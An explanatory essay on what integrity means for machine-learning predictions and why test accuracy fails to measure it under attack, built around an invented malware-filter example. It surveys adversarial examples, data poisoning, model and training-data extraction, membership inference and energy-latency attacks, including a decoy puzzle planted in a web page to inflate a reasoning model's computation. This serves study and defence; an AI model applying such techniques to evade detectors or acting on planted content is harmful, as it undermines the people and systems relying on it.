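# Integrity of machine-learning predictions, and why test accuracy does not measure it under attack

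## What does it mean for a model's predictions to have integrity?

A machine-learning model's predictions have integrity if they match the outcomes they are supposed to match, even when someone is trying to make them wrong. The term comes from computer security, where engineers usually want integrity alongside confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (the service works when people need it). Test accuracy measures how often a model is right when nobody is choosing inputs to make it fail.

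A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A malware filter, for example, reads a software file and outputs either "malicious" or "clean". Engineers build the filter from files that analysts have already labelled, instead of writing its rules by hand. They describe each file as a list of numbers called features and pick a function h_θ(x), where x stands for the features and θ for a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training adjusts θ to narrow the gap between the function's outputs and the labels. The engineers then run the finished model on a held-out test set. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) stress in *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning, that the test files must not overlap with the training files, because a model could do well on the training files just by memorising them. Test accuracy is the share of the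 held-out files on which the model's output matches the label.

Take an invented test set of 10,000 files, 9,000 of them clean and 1,000 malicious, with these results:

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Clean files | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The filter classifies 950 + 8,910 = 9,860 files correctly, so its accuracy is 98.6%. It blocks 90 clean files (false positives, 1% of clean files) and lets through 50 malicious files (false negatives, 5% of malicious files). Accuracy somewhat overstates how well the filter works, because most of the files are clean and a program that let everything through would still score 90%. A user who worries about infection probably cares more that the filter misses one malicious file in twenty.

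The table does not account for anyone who wants to raise that one in twenty. Security researchers describe such an adversary in a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and can change. The filter's adversary might be a malware author who wants one particular file to pass as clean. He can submit files and read the verdicts but cannot see the parameters, and he may edit his file however he likes as long as it still does its damage. Another malware author might have a stolen copy of the whole model. The same filter could withstand the first but not the second, which is why Papernot and colleagues measure a system's security only against stated goals and capabilities.

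### Permission or output

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, gives the classical definition of integrity, which is assurance that a system "can be modified only by authorized parties". Applying this definition to the malware filter means asking who changed its code, parameters or training data, and whether they were allowed to.

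Under the output-based definition, an attack on integrity is one that induces "particular outputs or behaviors of the adversary's choosing", as Papernot and colleagues put it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly describes an attacker who deliberately makes the system misperform against its intended objectives and make predictions that serve the attacker's objective.

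The two definitions often give the same answer. An attacker who breaks into the server and overwrites the filter's parameters so that his malware passes has breached integrity under both. They give different answers for an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. Suppose the malware author pads his file with harmless instructions until the filter labels it "clean", though it still does its damage. This is a breach only under the output-based definition, because the author has not touched the filter and has submitted his own file through the same channel as every other customer.

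The Microsoft catalogue shows this tension. Siva Kumar and colleagues list "perturbation attacks", their name for attacks of this sort, as compromising integrity. Yet they also record that these attacks don't violate the traditional notion of access or authorisation, since the attacker prepares the altered input offline and then queries the system legitimately. One of their cases is noise on an X-ray image that turns a "normal" prediction into an "abnormal" one. Read literally, their definition excludes this case, although their table includes it. The table seems right, because misread scans would be a problem for a hospital even if all access to the system was authorised.

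The classical definition can also be breached without changing any output, as when a stranger breaks in and swaps the model file for another with identical predictions. An employee who has permission to update the filter, and uses it to plant a weakness for a friend's malware, does not breach the definition, because the changes were authorised. The definition does not clearly settle some other cases. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, learned from its users' conversations, so hostile users could change its later behaviour by talking to it. They were authorised to talk to it, but it is unclear whether that made them authorised to modify the model.

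Both definitions require an attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude ordinary inaccuracy. The security technologist Bruce Schneier includes it. In *The Age of Integrity* (2025), an essay on his blog Schneier on Security, he separates a narrow sense of integrity (nobody has tampered with the data) from a broad one (the data is correct and accurate from collection to deletion), and argues that a system that fails to guarantee accuracy has suffered an integrity breach even if nobody manipulated anything. He counts stickers on road signs that fool a driving system as integrity violations, and calls integrity the biggest security problem for anyone building an AI system. In an April 2025 talk, published as *AI and Trust*, he had already described trust in AI as "much more an integrity problem" than one of confidentiality. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that by March 2026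 his example of an integrity failure without an attacker was the faulty CrowdStrike update that knocked out Windows machines around the world in July 2024.

Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's essay, objected to the broad sense of integrity. He argued that integrity means carrying data from one point to another unchanged, so garbage that arrives as the same garbage has perfect integrity, and whether the input was true is a separate matter. Another worry is that if every wrong answer is an integrity failure, then all 140 of the malware filter's test errors were integrity failures, and "integrity" is just another name for accuracy. Papernot and colleagues come close to equating the two when they write that integrity is what accuracy and most other performance metrics centre on.

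Integrity differs from accuracy because it depends on how much control an attacker has over the errors. On the test, 50 malicious files out of 1,000 got through. A malware author who submits one malicious file without testing it first has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of success. An author who can keep editing the file until the verdict flips may have a far better chance, but the test accuracy is 98.6% in both cases. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) includes this difference in its formal model. In that model, a system is complete if it behaves as expected when no adversary interferes. Security is defined separately, through a game in which an adversary with stated capabilities tries to cause unexpected behaviour. A good test score is evidence of completeness in this sense. It does not provide what Schneier's verb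 "guarantee" requires, because an average over 10,000 files cannot guarantee a correct verdict on a file that an attacker has worked on.

### Expected by whom?

All of this depends on an "expected" or "intended" output, which can mean at least three things. When Papernot and colleagues describe training, the expected output is the label in the dataset. The "intended objectives" of Vassilev and colleagues refer to the system designer's purpose. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) defines integrity as correctness, which for many tasks means what a competent person would conclude.

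The label, the designer's intention and the competent person's answer usually agree. With only two possible answers, as for the malware filter, at least two of the three must agree, so an example where all three differ needs more possible answers. Papernot describes a medical insurer's model that must put every applicant into one of three classes, "high risk of cancer", "high risk of diabetes" or "low risk", and a patient whose records show only that he is nearsighted. The following details are added to Papernot's account. Whoever labelled the data treated any visit to an eye clinic as a sign of diabetic eye disease, so the patient's label is "high risk of diabetes". The insurer built the model to identify expensive applicants, and wants "low risk" for anyone without a warning sign. A physician would refuse to choose a class, because nearsightedness is not evidence about either disease.

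If the model outputs "high risk of diabetes", the test counts the answer as correct, but it fails the insurer and the physician sees no basis for it. Papernot's own point is that a model of this design cannot abstain, so it has to pick one of its trained classes even when none fits, and that people still expect correct predictions on inputs nobody has checked.

Labels are useful because anyone can count how many predictions match them. But they exist only for inputs in the dataset, and an adversarial example is a new input. To say that the filter got the padded file wrong, we need evidence from outside the dataset, in this case what the file does when it runs. For a stop sign with stickers on it, we rely on a driver's ability to see that it is still a stop sign. So the output-based definition cannot rest on labels alone, even though accuracy does.

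Defining integrity by the designer's intention also raises problems. Villa and colleagues note that if a developer trains a model to assert that elephants can fly, the assertion is in line with the model's objectives, and that users, application developers and regulators may want different things. In their formalism, each output must satisfy a predicate φ, a yes-or-no condition chosen by whoever applies the formalism. This seems right as far as it goes, but a claim of integrity then has no definite content until somebody specifies whose φ it refers to. The choice is easier for a malware filter but still not trivial, because attackers use the same remote-control software that companies install on their employees' computers.

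### The stated model ran

A customer of a hosted model sees only the answer and cannot tell which model produced it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a language-model provider might quietly save money: serve a smaller model, store the parameters at lower precision, skip layers, or return a cached answer to a similar request. Integrity of computation means that the stated model produced this output from this input. This matters for test scores because the 98.6% was measured on the original filter, and the customer does not know the accuracy of a substitute.

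The oldest safeguard is a signed model file. The publisher computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. The operator recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. A match is strong evidence that the file is the one the publisher released, but it doesn't show what the server later ran.

Trusted hardware goes further by running code in an isolated region that the operating system cannot reach and issuing a signed statement (an attestation) of which code ran there. Song objects that this moves the customer's trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance against attackers who infer secrets from timing or power use. A more important limit for predictions, described in the survey *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022), is that isolating the prediction step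 does not control the data going in or the answer coming out. An adversarial example enters the protected region like any other input, and an attacker on the server can replace the answer once it has left. Sensors can sign the data they record, but the signature does not cover labels that people add later, and someone can still rearrange the scene in front of a camera that has not been tampered with.

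A cryptographic proof of inference removes the hardware vendor from the picture. In the scheme of Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights W (the model's parameters) so that nobody can swap them later. With each answer y the provider then attaches a proof that

y = F(W, x, r),

where x is the customer's prompt, r is a random seed that the provider did not choose, and F is the model's function, specified down to every rounding step. Anyone can check the proof without holding the weights. The price is time. Solberg's system needs 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) through a model with 32 billion parameters, and proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *zkComposer* (2026) reports a much worse ratio for an earlier system, zkGPT: 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the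 same machine generated in 94.55 milliseconds, or roughly 1,560 to one. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found no such proofs among the products of four vendors and judged the overhead orders of magnitude too high for commercial use on frontier models. Solberg's estimate two months later, 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, makes that verdict look less secure. However, his proofs do not keep the weights secret, so he intends them for models whose weights are already public and for auditors.

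Such a proof establishes only that the specified model's output was computed faithfully. *zkComposer* uses "correct" in this sense when it describes the client as checking that the response is the correct output of the specified model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) separates two obligations: the encoded computation must capture the intended model, and a cheat must not be able to prove a false statement about that computation. A system can meet both with a model that is wrong about the file in hand. If the malware filter came with a valid signature, an attestation and a proof, all three would check out on the padded file even though the filter wrongly labels it "clean".

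Even the ordinary accuracy figure does not automatically carry over to a model whose computation can be proved. To make the computation exactly provable, Solberg replaces the original model with a version that works in whole numbers. On one standard body of text, this version's top choice for the next token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions. On two question-answering benchmarks, the gap is under two percentage points for the two models he tested. Solberg therefore wants anyone who deploys such a system to report the provable version's accuracy separately. Song states explicitly that his own system does not aim to ensure that what external tools return to a model is true.

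*VeriLoRA* (2025) distinguishes verifiable inference from verifiable testing, in which a proof certifies a model's accuracy without revealing the model or the test data. For the malware filter, such a proof would prevent a vendor from inventing the 98.6% accuracy figure, but it would remain valid even if a malware author found a malicious file that gets past the filter.

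## How do attacks on integrity, confidentiality and availability differ?

One attacker might want to slip a malicious file past the filter. A competitor of the vendor might instead want the filter to block so many harmless programs that customers uninstall it. Someone else may want a copy of the model, or want to know whose files the vendor trained it on. Researchers group these aims under integrity, availability and confidentiality, respectively, but they have defined the categories differently over the years, and some attacks do not fit neatly into any of them. These differences matter for evaluation because test accuracy can fall sharply under one attack, barely change under another that does more damage, and stay the same while someone copies the model.

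### Which error does the attacker want?

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed an early scheme for classifying attacks on systems that label network traffic as "normal" or "intrusion". An integrity attack makes the system label intrusions as normal, producing false negatives. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes unusable, and an administrator may switch it off.

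Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) tied availability more closely to false positives. The paper starts from two goals: a filter should keep attackers away from whatever it protects, and attackers should not be able to use it to disrupt normal work. A malicious file that gets through can do damage, so false negatives go with integrity. When the filter blocks a clean file, the filter itself disrupts normal work, so false positives usually go with availability. In one example, an unscrupulous merchant wants a filter to block a competitor's sales traffic as if it were an intrusion.

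They combine this distinction with two others. An attack is causative if it influences the training data, and exploratory if it acts only on the trained classifier. It is targeted if the attacker cares about one particular input, and indiscriminate if almost any input will do. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. In a causative integrity attack on a spam filter, for example, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might first send the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot distinguish the two, so if it retrains on the harmless message, it learns to let the advertisement through.

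Suppose attackers learn to disguise their files, so that the malware filter passes 900 of the 1,000 malicious ones. In a separate attack, someone corrupts the filter so that it blocks 4,500 of the 9,000 clean files.

| | No attack | Integrity attack | Availability attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files blocked (of 1,000) | 950 | 100 | 950 |
| Clean files blocked (of 9,000) | 90 | 90 | 4,500 |
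| Detection rate | 95% | 10% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 90.1% | 54.5% |

The integrity attack lowers accuracy by 8.5 points, to (100 + 8,910) / 10,000 = 90.1%, but the filter now stops only one malicious file in ten. Its accuracy is barely better than the 90% it would get by letting every file through. The availability attack lowers accuracy by 44.1 points, to (950 + 4,500) / 10,000 = 54.5%, but the filter still catches as much malware as before. Judged by accuracy alone, the availability attack would seem about five times as bad.

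That ranking depends on the proportion of malicious files in the test set. With the same error rates on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 clean files, the integrity attack would lower accuracy to 54.5%, and the availability attack would lower it only to 72.5%.

Accuracy also reflects these attacks only if somebody reruns the test on affected files. If attackers start disguising their files after the test, the vendor's published 98.6% does not change. Users would probably notice the availability attack anyway, because their own programs would stop working, whereas an infection can stay hidden. Barreno and colleagues similarly note in the 2010 paper that users who detect a failure may abandon the system, but that an undetected failure can carry even greater risks.

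An attacker can also use false positives to get spam delivered. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a "dictionary attack" on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. The attacker sends messages that contain a very large vocabulary, possibly every word in the language. Once the filter has trained on them, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and keeps legitimate mail out of the inbox. The user is then likely to disable the filter and see the spammer's advertisements, so an attack on availability can achieve the goal of an integrity attack.

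### Outputs, access and secrets

Classifying attacks by the type of error they cause leaves out attacks that steal information, so Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third violation. In a privacy violation, the attacker uses the filter's responses to infer confidential information from the learning process. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues defined the attacker's goals in terms of outputs and access, so their definition of integrity covers errors of either kind. An availability attack reduces the quality or speed of the outputs, or prevents access to them. A confidentiality attack exposes the model or its training data.

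They add that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation". This seems right, because a model is a function, and h_θ(x) has a value for every file x whether or not a customer receives it. How long the customer waits depends on the machine that computes the value, its queue and the operator's rules for slow requests. We can ask whether a model's outputs are right, or whether they reveal its training data, without knowing any of this.

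In their 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise as three goals of attacks on predictive systems. They use "privacy" for the theft of a model as well as for leaks about people, because researchers in the field tend to. "Confidentiality" is more common in computer security and fits the theft of a malware filter better.

For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs. Suppose someone tricks a chatbot into giving instructions for making a weapon. The chatbot is still available, has leaked nothing about its training data or parameters, and may have made no factual mistake. But the owner expected it to refuse, so misuse also violates integrity if integrity means doing what the designer intended. The separate category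 is still useful because the attacker is often the user and the harm may fall on third parties.

### Attacks that leave every prediction alone

An attacker who only sends queries and reads the answers does not change θ. Every prediction on the test set stays the same, so accuracy remains 98.6% whatever the attacker learns.

He might learn the model itself, which is called model extraction. For a very simple model this takes only school algebra. Suppose the malware filter were a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability p that the file is malicious:

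log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Each query with known features and an exact p gives one linear equation in the d weights and the constant b, so d + 1 suitably chosen files are enough to solve for the whole model.

Neural networks are harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exact extraction is impossible, and that even finding a model that computes the same function is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But an attacker can settle for a copy that performs about as well, or for part of the original. In one attack on commercial language models, researchers used queries to work out the width of the models' internal layers, which had not been public, and to recover one layer of parameters, up to symmetries.

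Training-data extraction recovers records or passages that a model has memorised. In an attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, researchers prompted the model with many openings and then identified which parts of its output came from the training text. Attackers generally extract more if they already know more. Researchers have extracted fragments of New York Times articles by giving a language model a single sentence to continue. The results are not always reliable, since a model may attach a real email address to the wrong person.

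Higher accuracy does not make a model less likely to leak its training data, and may sometimes require the memorisation that leads to such leaks. Vassilev and colleagues mention work in which researchers constructed two learning tasks where a model has to memorise training data to reach high accuracy.

### Membership inference, and another misleading average

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the model's training data. If that data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

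The simplest method uses the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Models tend to have lower loss on examples they were trained on, so the attacker guesses that x was in the training set if its loss is below some threshold. But some examples are easy, and any decent model has low loss on them even if it wasn't trained on them. Setting a separate threshold for each example greatly improves the attack, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024).

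Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed a stronger version, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA. The attacker trains models of his own on similar data, some with x and some without it, and records the score that each one gives to x's correct label. He fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on x and another to the rest. Then he looks up the score s that the target model gives, and computes

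Λ = p(s | x in the training set) / p(s | x not in the training set).

If Λ exceeds a threshold τ, he declares x a member. With a higher τ, he mistakes fewer non-members for members but misses more members.

Researchers had mostly judged membership inference attacks by their average accuracy. Carlini and colleagues object that an average does not show whether the attacker can identify anyone with confidence. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 people whose data trained the model (members) and 1,000 outsiders, Attack A is right about 60% of each group, so its accuracy is 60%. But 400 of the 1,000 people it labels as members are outsiders, so the label is weak evidence that someone is a member. Attack B identifies 100 members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. It exposes those 100 people even though its accuracy is (100 + 950) / 2,000 = 52.5%, barely better than guessing.

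They propose reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack finds) at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. B finds 10% of members with no false positives if it answers "non-member" wherever it would have tossed a coin. A can reach a false-positive rate of 0.1% only by discarding nearly all its positive answers at random, which leaves it with 0.15% of members. Most earlier attacks performed poorly on this measure, and LiRA was ten times as powerful as they were at low false-positive rates.

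Large language models are harder targets for membership inference because developers train them on larger datasets with fewer passes over the data, so a single passage leaves a weaker trace. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason some recent attacks test for a whole dataset and pool the evidence from its individual passages. False positives also remain a problem. Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, report that existing methods often mistake non-members for members.

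LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on these models because the attacker has to train many others for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, ran it on models of up to 1 billion parameters. The attack could succeed, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. This result is fairly reassuring for a typical record but less so for unusual ones, because the AUC is an average and can stay below 0.7 even if the attack identifies a few records almost every time.

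*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of test loss to training loss. It suggests monitoring this ratio, which developers can calculate from numbers they already have, as a proxy for privacy risk. Test accuracy alone cannot replace this ratio, because two models with the same test accuracy may differ a lot in how much better they do on their training data.

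### Correct answers that cost too much

Energy-latency attacks make a model do far more computation than usual. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes the original "sponge examples" as inputs that maximise the resources a prediction uses while leaving the predicted class unchanged. A single sponge input raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports increases of up to 6,000 times in energy use and delay on real translation services.

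Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, are an obvious target. In the attack of Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, someone plants a decoy puzzle in a web page that the model will consult. The user asks an ordinary question. The model works through the puzzle in reasoning text that users often cannot see, and then answers the question correctly. If q is the question, z the clean page and z* the doctored one, the attacker looks for a z* that makes

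R(q, z*) ≫ R(q, z), while the answer stays about the same,

where R counts the reasoning tokens. So correct answers are part of the attacker's objective, because a wrong one might make the user suspicious. Reasoning tokens rose by factors of up to 13, 46 and 12 on three sets of questions. The puzzles that cost the models most were not the ones people find hardest: across three models, Sudokus took 21,080 tokens on average, and problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923.

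A system under this attack could pass an accuracy test, because it need not make any classification errors. The 2006 definition of availability requires a great many errors, so it does not cover this attack. The 2010 definition does, because Barreno and colleagues wrote that denial of service comes "usually via false positives", which allows for other causes. If the operator has computers to spare, "availability" is not quite the right word, because the user gets a correct answer a little late and the operator pays for up to 46 times as much reasoning. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) lists higher energy costs and drained batteries among attackers' aims, along with denial of service.

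An attacker who controls a few updates during training, perhaps because the owner has outsourced it, can also make the model use more energy on every input, as Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*. Specialised chips save time by skipping multiplications by zero, and the poisoned model produces few zeros to skip. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) describes the drop in accuracy from this kind of poisoning as unnoticeable.

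Some evidence suggests that availability is a property of the whole system. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that most latency attacks aimed at the model work poorly in production, and presents an attack on the scheduler instead, the software that allocates computing resources among requests. Defenders can also work outside the model. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) suggests stopping any request that exceeds a time or energy limit and returning an error. Unusually long legitimate requests may fail as a result, but the service keeps running for other users.

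### Attacks that fit more than one category

Integrity is harder to define by error type when there are more than two classes. Papernot and colleagues count false positives in face recognition as attacks on integrity, since a false match lets a stranger log in. This differs from Barreno and colleagues' scheme mostly in wording. Barreno and colleagues use "positive" for the malicious class, so they would call an accepted impostor a false negative.

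Road signs are a better counterexample, because neither class is hostile when stickers make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit, so the error is neither a false positive nor a false negative. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that the extension to more than two classes was not straightforward and left it for future work. Even SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure", and Huang and colleagues plot their results twice, once counting only legitimate mail labelled "spam" and once also counting the mail labelled "unsure".

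The output-based definition works well for the stop sign, but less well for another case from Papernot and colleagues, in which an attacker shows a self-driving car images that make it stop immediately on a highway. This is an integrity violation for the car's vision model, which produces a wrong output of the attacker's choosing, and a denial of service for the drivers stuck behind the car. Both descriptions seem correct, and which one to use depends on whether we are evaluating the model or the traffic system.

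Poisoning that makes a model worse at everything is also hard to classify. Papernot and colleagues classify poisoning as an attack on integrity, although they note that an attacker with no limits could make the system completely unavailable. Vassilev and colleagues classify indiscriminate damage as an attack on availability, and reserve integrity for poisoning that affects a small set of inputs. Their division helps evaluators because widespread damage usually shows up in accuracy and other standard metrics, while damage to a few inputs may not.

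However, they don't apply it consistently. Their examples of availability poisoning include an attack on intrusion detectors in industrial plants. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector retrains, so that the detector later misses real attacks. These misses are false negatives, and operators may think a detector that raises no alarm is working well. Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can change training examples but not their labels, appears in their index under both availability and integrity.

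The three categories are most useful for deciding what to measure. Which category a poisoned model falls into probably matters little. For the malware filter, an evaluator could report four measurements that accuracy does not replace: the detection rate on disguised files, the false-positive rate, the waiting time under hostile requests, and the share of training records that an attacker can identify with confidence.

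The categories also help show which attacks a defence does not protect against, though they are too coarse to do this alone. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much the result can depend on any single record, so it limits membership inference. But Vassilev and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, which they put in the same category as membership inference.

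An attack on confidentiality can lead to an attack on integrity. Suppose the malware author extracts a good copy of the filter. This violates only confidentiality, since customers still get the same verdicts. But he can now try thousands of edits on his own computer, where the vendor cannot see them, and submit only the version that his copy labels "clean". Vassilev and colleagues write that extraction is often "a step toward other attacks", and that preventing it can therefore reduce attacks that depend on knowing the parameters. It is less clear how much this protects the filter, because an attacker without a close copy can train a substitute model, and files that fool the substitute sometimes fool the filter too.

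## What must be true for test accuracy to predict accuracy in use?

The malware filter labelled 98.6% of its 10,000 test files correctly, and its vendor would like to promise customers about the same accuracy on their own files. To do so, the vendor must first infer the filter's accuracy on the population the test files came from, and then infer from that its accuracy on the files customers receive. With 10,000 test files, the first inference is statistically fairly safe. The second depends on assumptions that a larger test of the same kind would not check.

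### From the test files to their population

Let D be the probability distribution that the test files come from. Each draw from D gives a file x and its correct label y. The draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that they all come from the same D and that no draw affects another. Score each prediction with a loss ℓ, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss of a filter h is its average loss over the whole of D:

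r(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) from D.

This is the probability that h gets a random file from D wrong. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody knows D. The empirical loss is the average over the n files in the test set:

r̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

For the filter it is 140/10,000 = 1.4%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent values, limits the chance that the two losses differ by much. For losses between 0 and 1,

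P(|r̂(h) − r(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To get a guarantee that fails with probability at most δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives ε = √(3.689 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. So for at least 95% of test sets of this size, the measured accuracy would be within about 1.4 percentage points of the expected accuracy. (The filter's error rate is also 1.4%, by coincidence.) Halving the margin requires four times as many files.

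Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it covers any loss between 0 and 1. If every prediction is either right or wrong, an exact calculation gives a narrower one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) put this margin at no more than 1 point for 10,000 examples, and less when accuracy is high. At 98.6% accuracy, it is a little over 0.2 points. An unlucky sample is therefore rarely a good reason to distrust a score from a test this large.

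### One model or a whole family

The derivation holds only if h is fixed before anyone draws the test files. It does not work for the training files, because training selects h for its accuracy on them. Similarly, if a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, the best of them will almost certainly get at least nine right, but we should not expect that person to do well on the next ten.

The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning deals with this by asking for a bound that holds for every function in a family H at once. If H has M functions, the chance that at least one of them breaks the bound is at most M times the chance for a single function, so the margin becomes

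ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n).

For a million functions and 10,000 training files it is 3.0 points. Papernot and colleagues state the PAC guarantee as

P(|r(h*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where h* has the lowest expected loss in H, and ĥ is the function that training found. They give two conditions for it. There must be enough training examples to bring the empirical loss of every function in H close to its expected loss, and training must find a function whose empirical loss is close to the lowest available. If the two losses are within ε/2 of each other for every function, and ĥ has the lowest empirical loss, then

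r(ĥ) ≤ r̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ r̂(h*) + ε/2 ≤ r(h*) + ε.

This guarantee compares ĥ only with the best function in its family, which may be bad. Counting the functions in the family also makes the guarantee useless for large models. A model with a million 32-bit parameters has a family of 2^32,000,000 functions, and even with a million training files the margin would be over 300 percentage points. Theorists have finer ways to measure the size of a family, but an engineer with a held-out test set doesn't need them, since Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the one finished model.

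Papernot and colleagues write that test accuracy typically estimates ε, or an error value correlated with it. More exactly, test accuracy estimates 1 − r(ĥ), because measuring how far ĥ is from the best function would also require r(h*), which nobody knows.

### What both guarantees take for granted

Both guarantees are about D. Papernot and colleagues point out that the usual procedure also relies on the data after deployment coming from D, and that most attacks work by changing the distribution in training or in use.

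The same 2016 survey used "benign" for a setting without adversaries. By 2018, researchers were using "benign environment" for the assumption that inputs in training and in use come independently from the same distribution. That assumption combines two conditions, that nobody wants the model to fail and that nothing else has changed. In 2019 Recht and colleagues used the phrase for an experiment with no adversary, in which accuracy still fell by more than ten points. It seems clearer to use "benign" only to mean that nobody selects data or inputs to make the model fail, and to treat other changes separately.

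Papernot argued in 2018 that almost all learning algorithms assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. He considered this assumption valid for many successful applications, such as machine translation and the game of Go. For security applications, he adapted Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. His version was that "when a model becomes a target, it starts to be vulnerable."

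For the filter's test accuracy to predict its accuracy in use, all of the following should hold:

- The files in use come from D. If they come from a different distribution D′, more test files from D only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.
- Nobody chooses the files in response to the filter. A malware author who finds one file that passes can send it to every customer. The files are then no longer independent, and a mistake that would count once in the test can happen a million times in use.
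- Nobody has tampered with the training or test data. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for a filter that learned from corrupted data, provided the test data is clean, because h can be any function fixed in advance. But an attacker may have planted a fault that appears only on files with almost no probability under D. If he has changed the test files too, the score describes accuracy on his version of them.
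- Average loss is the loss that matters. If a single missed file can shut down a hospital, the average over 10,000 files says little about the risk. The loss used here also treats a missed malicious file and a blocked clean file as equally bad.
- The vendor has not adapted the filter to the test. A vendor who tries 1,000 versions on one test set and reports the best is choosing from a family again. The margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 points if the vendor fixed all the versions in advance, and this calculation no longer applies if each version responds to earlier scores.

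Papernot and colleagues prove a lower bound on what an adversary costs. Suppose one is present with probability q and supplies files from another distribution A. Suppose also that every function in H, including the one best suited to A, has an expected loss on A at least α higher than r(h*), the lowest loss that H allows on D. Then for any h in H,

(1 − q) r_D(h) + q r_A(h) ≥ (1 − q) r_D(h*) + q (r_D(h*) + α) = r_D(h*) + qα.

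If h* has a loss of 1.4%, the adversary is present one time in ten, and α is 50 points, then every filter in the family has an expected loss of at least 6.4%. More data would not lower this bound, because it already assumes the best function in H. However, the theorem also assumes that an attack this effective exists, and Papernot and colleagues do not say when one does.

### Errors where the test almost never looks

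Expected loss weights each error by its probability. Suppose the filter is wrong about every file in a region of the input space that has a probability of one in a billion under D. The region adds only one billionth to the expected loss, even though an attacker can choose all his files from it. A test of 10,000 files has about one chance in 100,000 of including a file from the region.

Papernot and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model has 100% accuracy but misclassifies many inputs in regions of zero probability. In an invented example, every file in D states its own length correctly in its header, because ordinary software fills in the header automatically. A filter could classify all of these files correctly but label any file with a wrong stated length "clean". Its expected accuracy would be 100%, and it would pass any test with files from D, but a malware author could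 get a malicious file past it by changing the length stated in the header.

A perfect test score doesn't prove that a model's expected accuracy is perfect. A filter that misclassifies an average of 3 files in 10,000 still has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 10,000 files.

An attacker can search a huge space of inputs. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 858,859 Android apps for testing malware detectors, describes the static properties of each app with 2,390 features, each present or absent. This allows 2^2,390 combinations, or about 10^719. Most of them probably correspond to no working app, so an attacker could not use them. But the training data gives the right answer for only a tiny part of the space, and the model extrapolates everywhere else.

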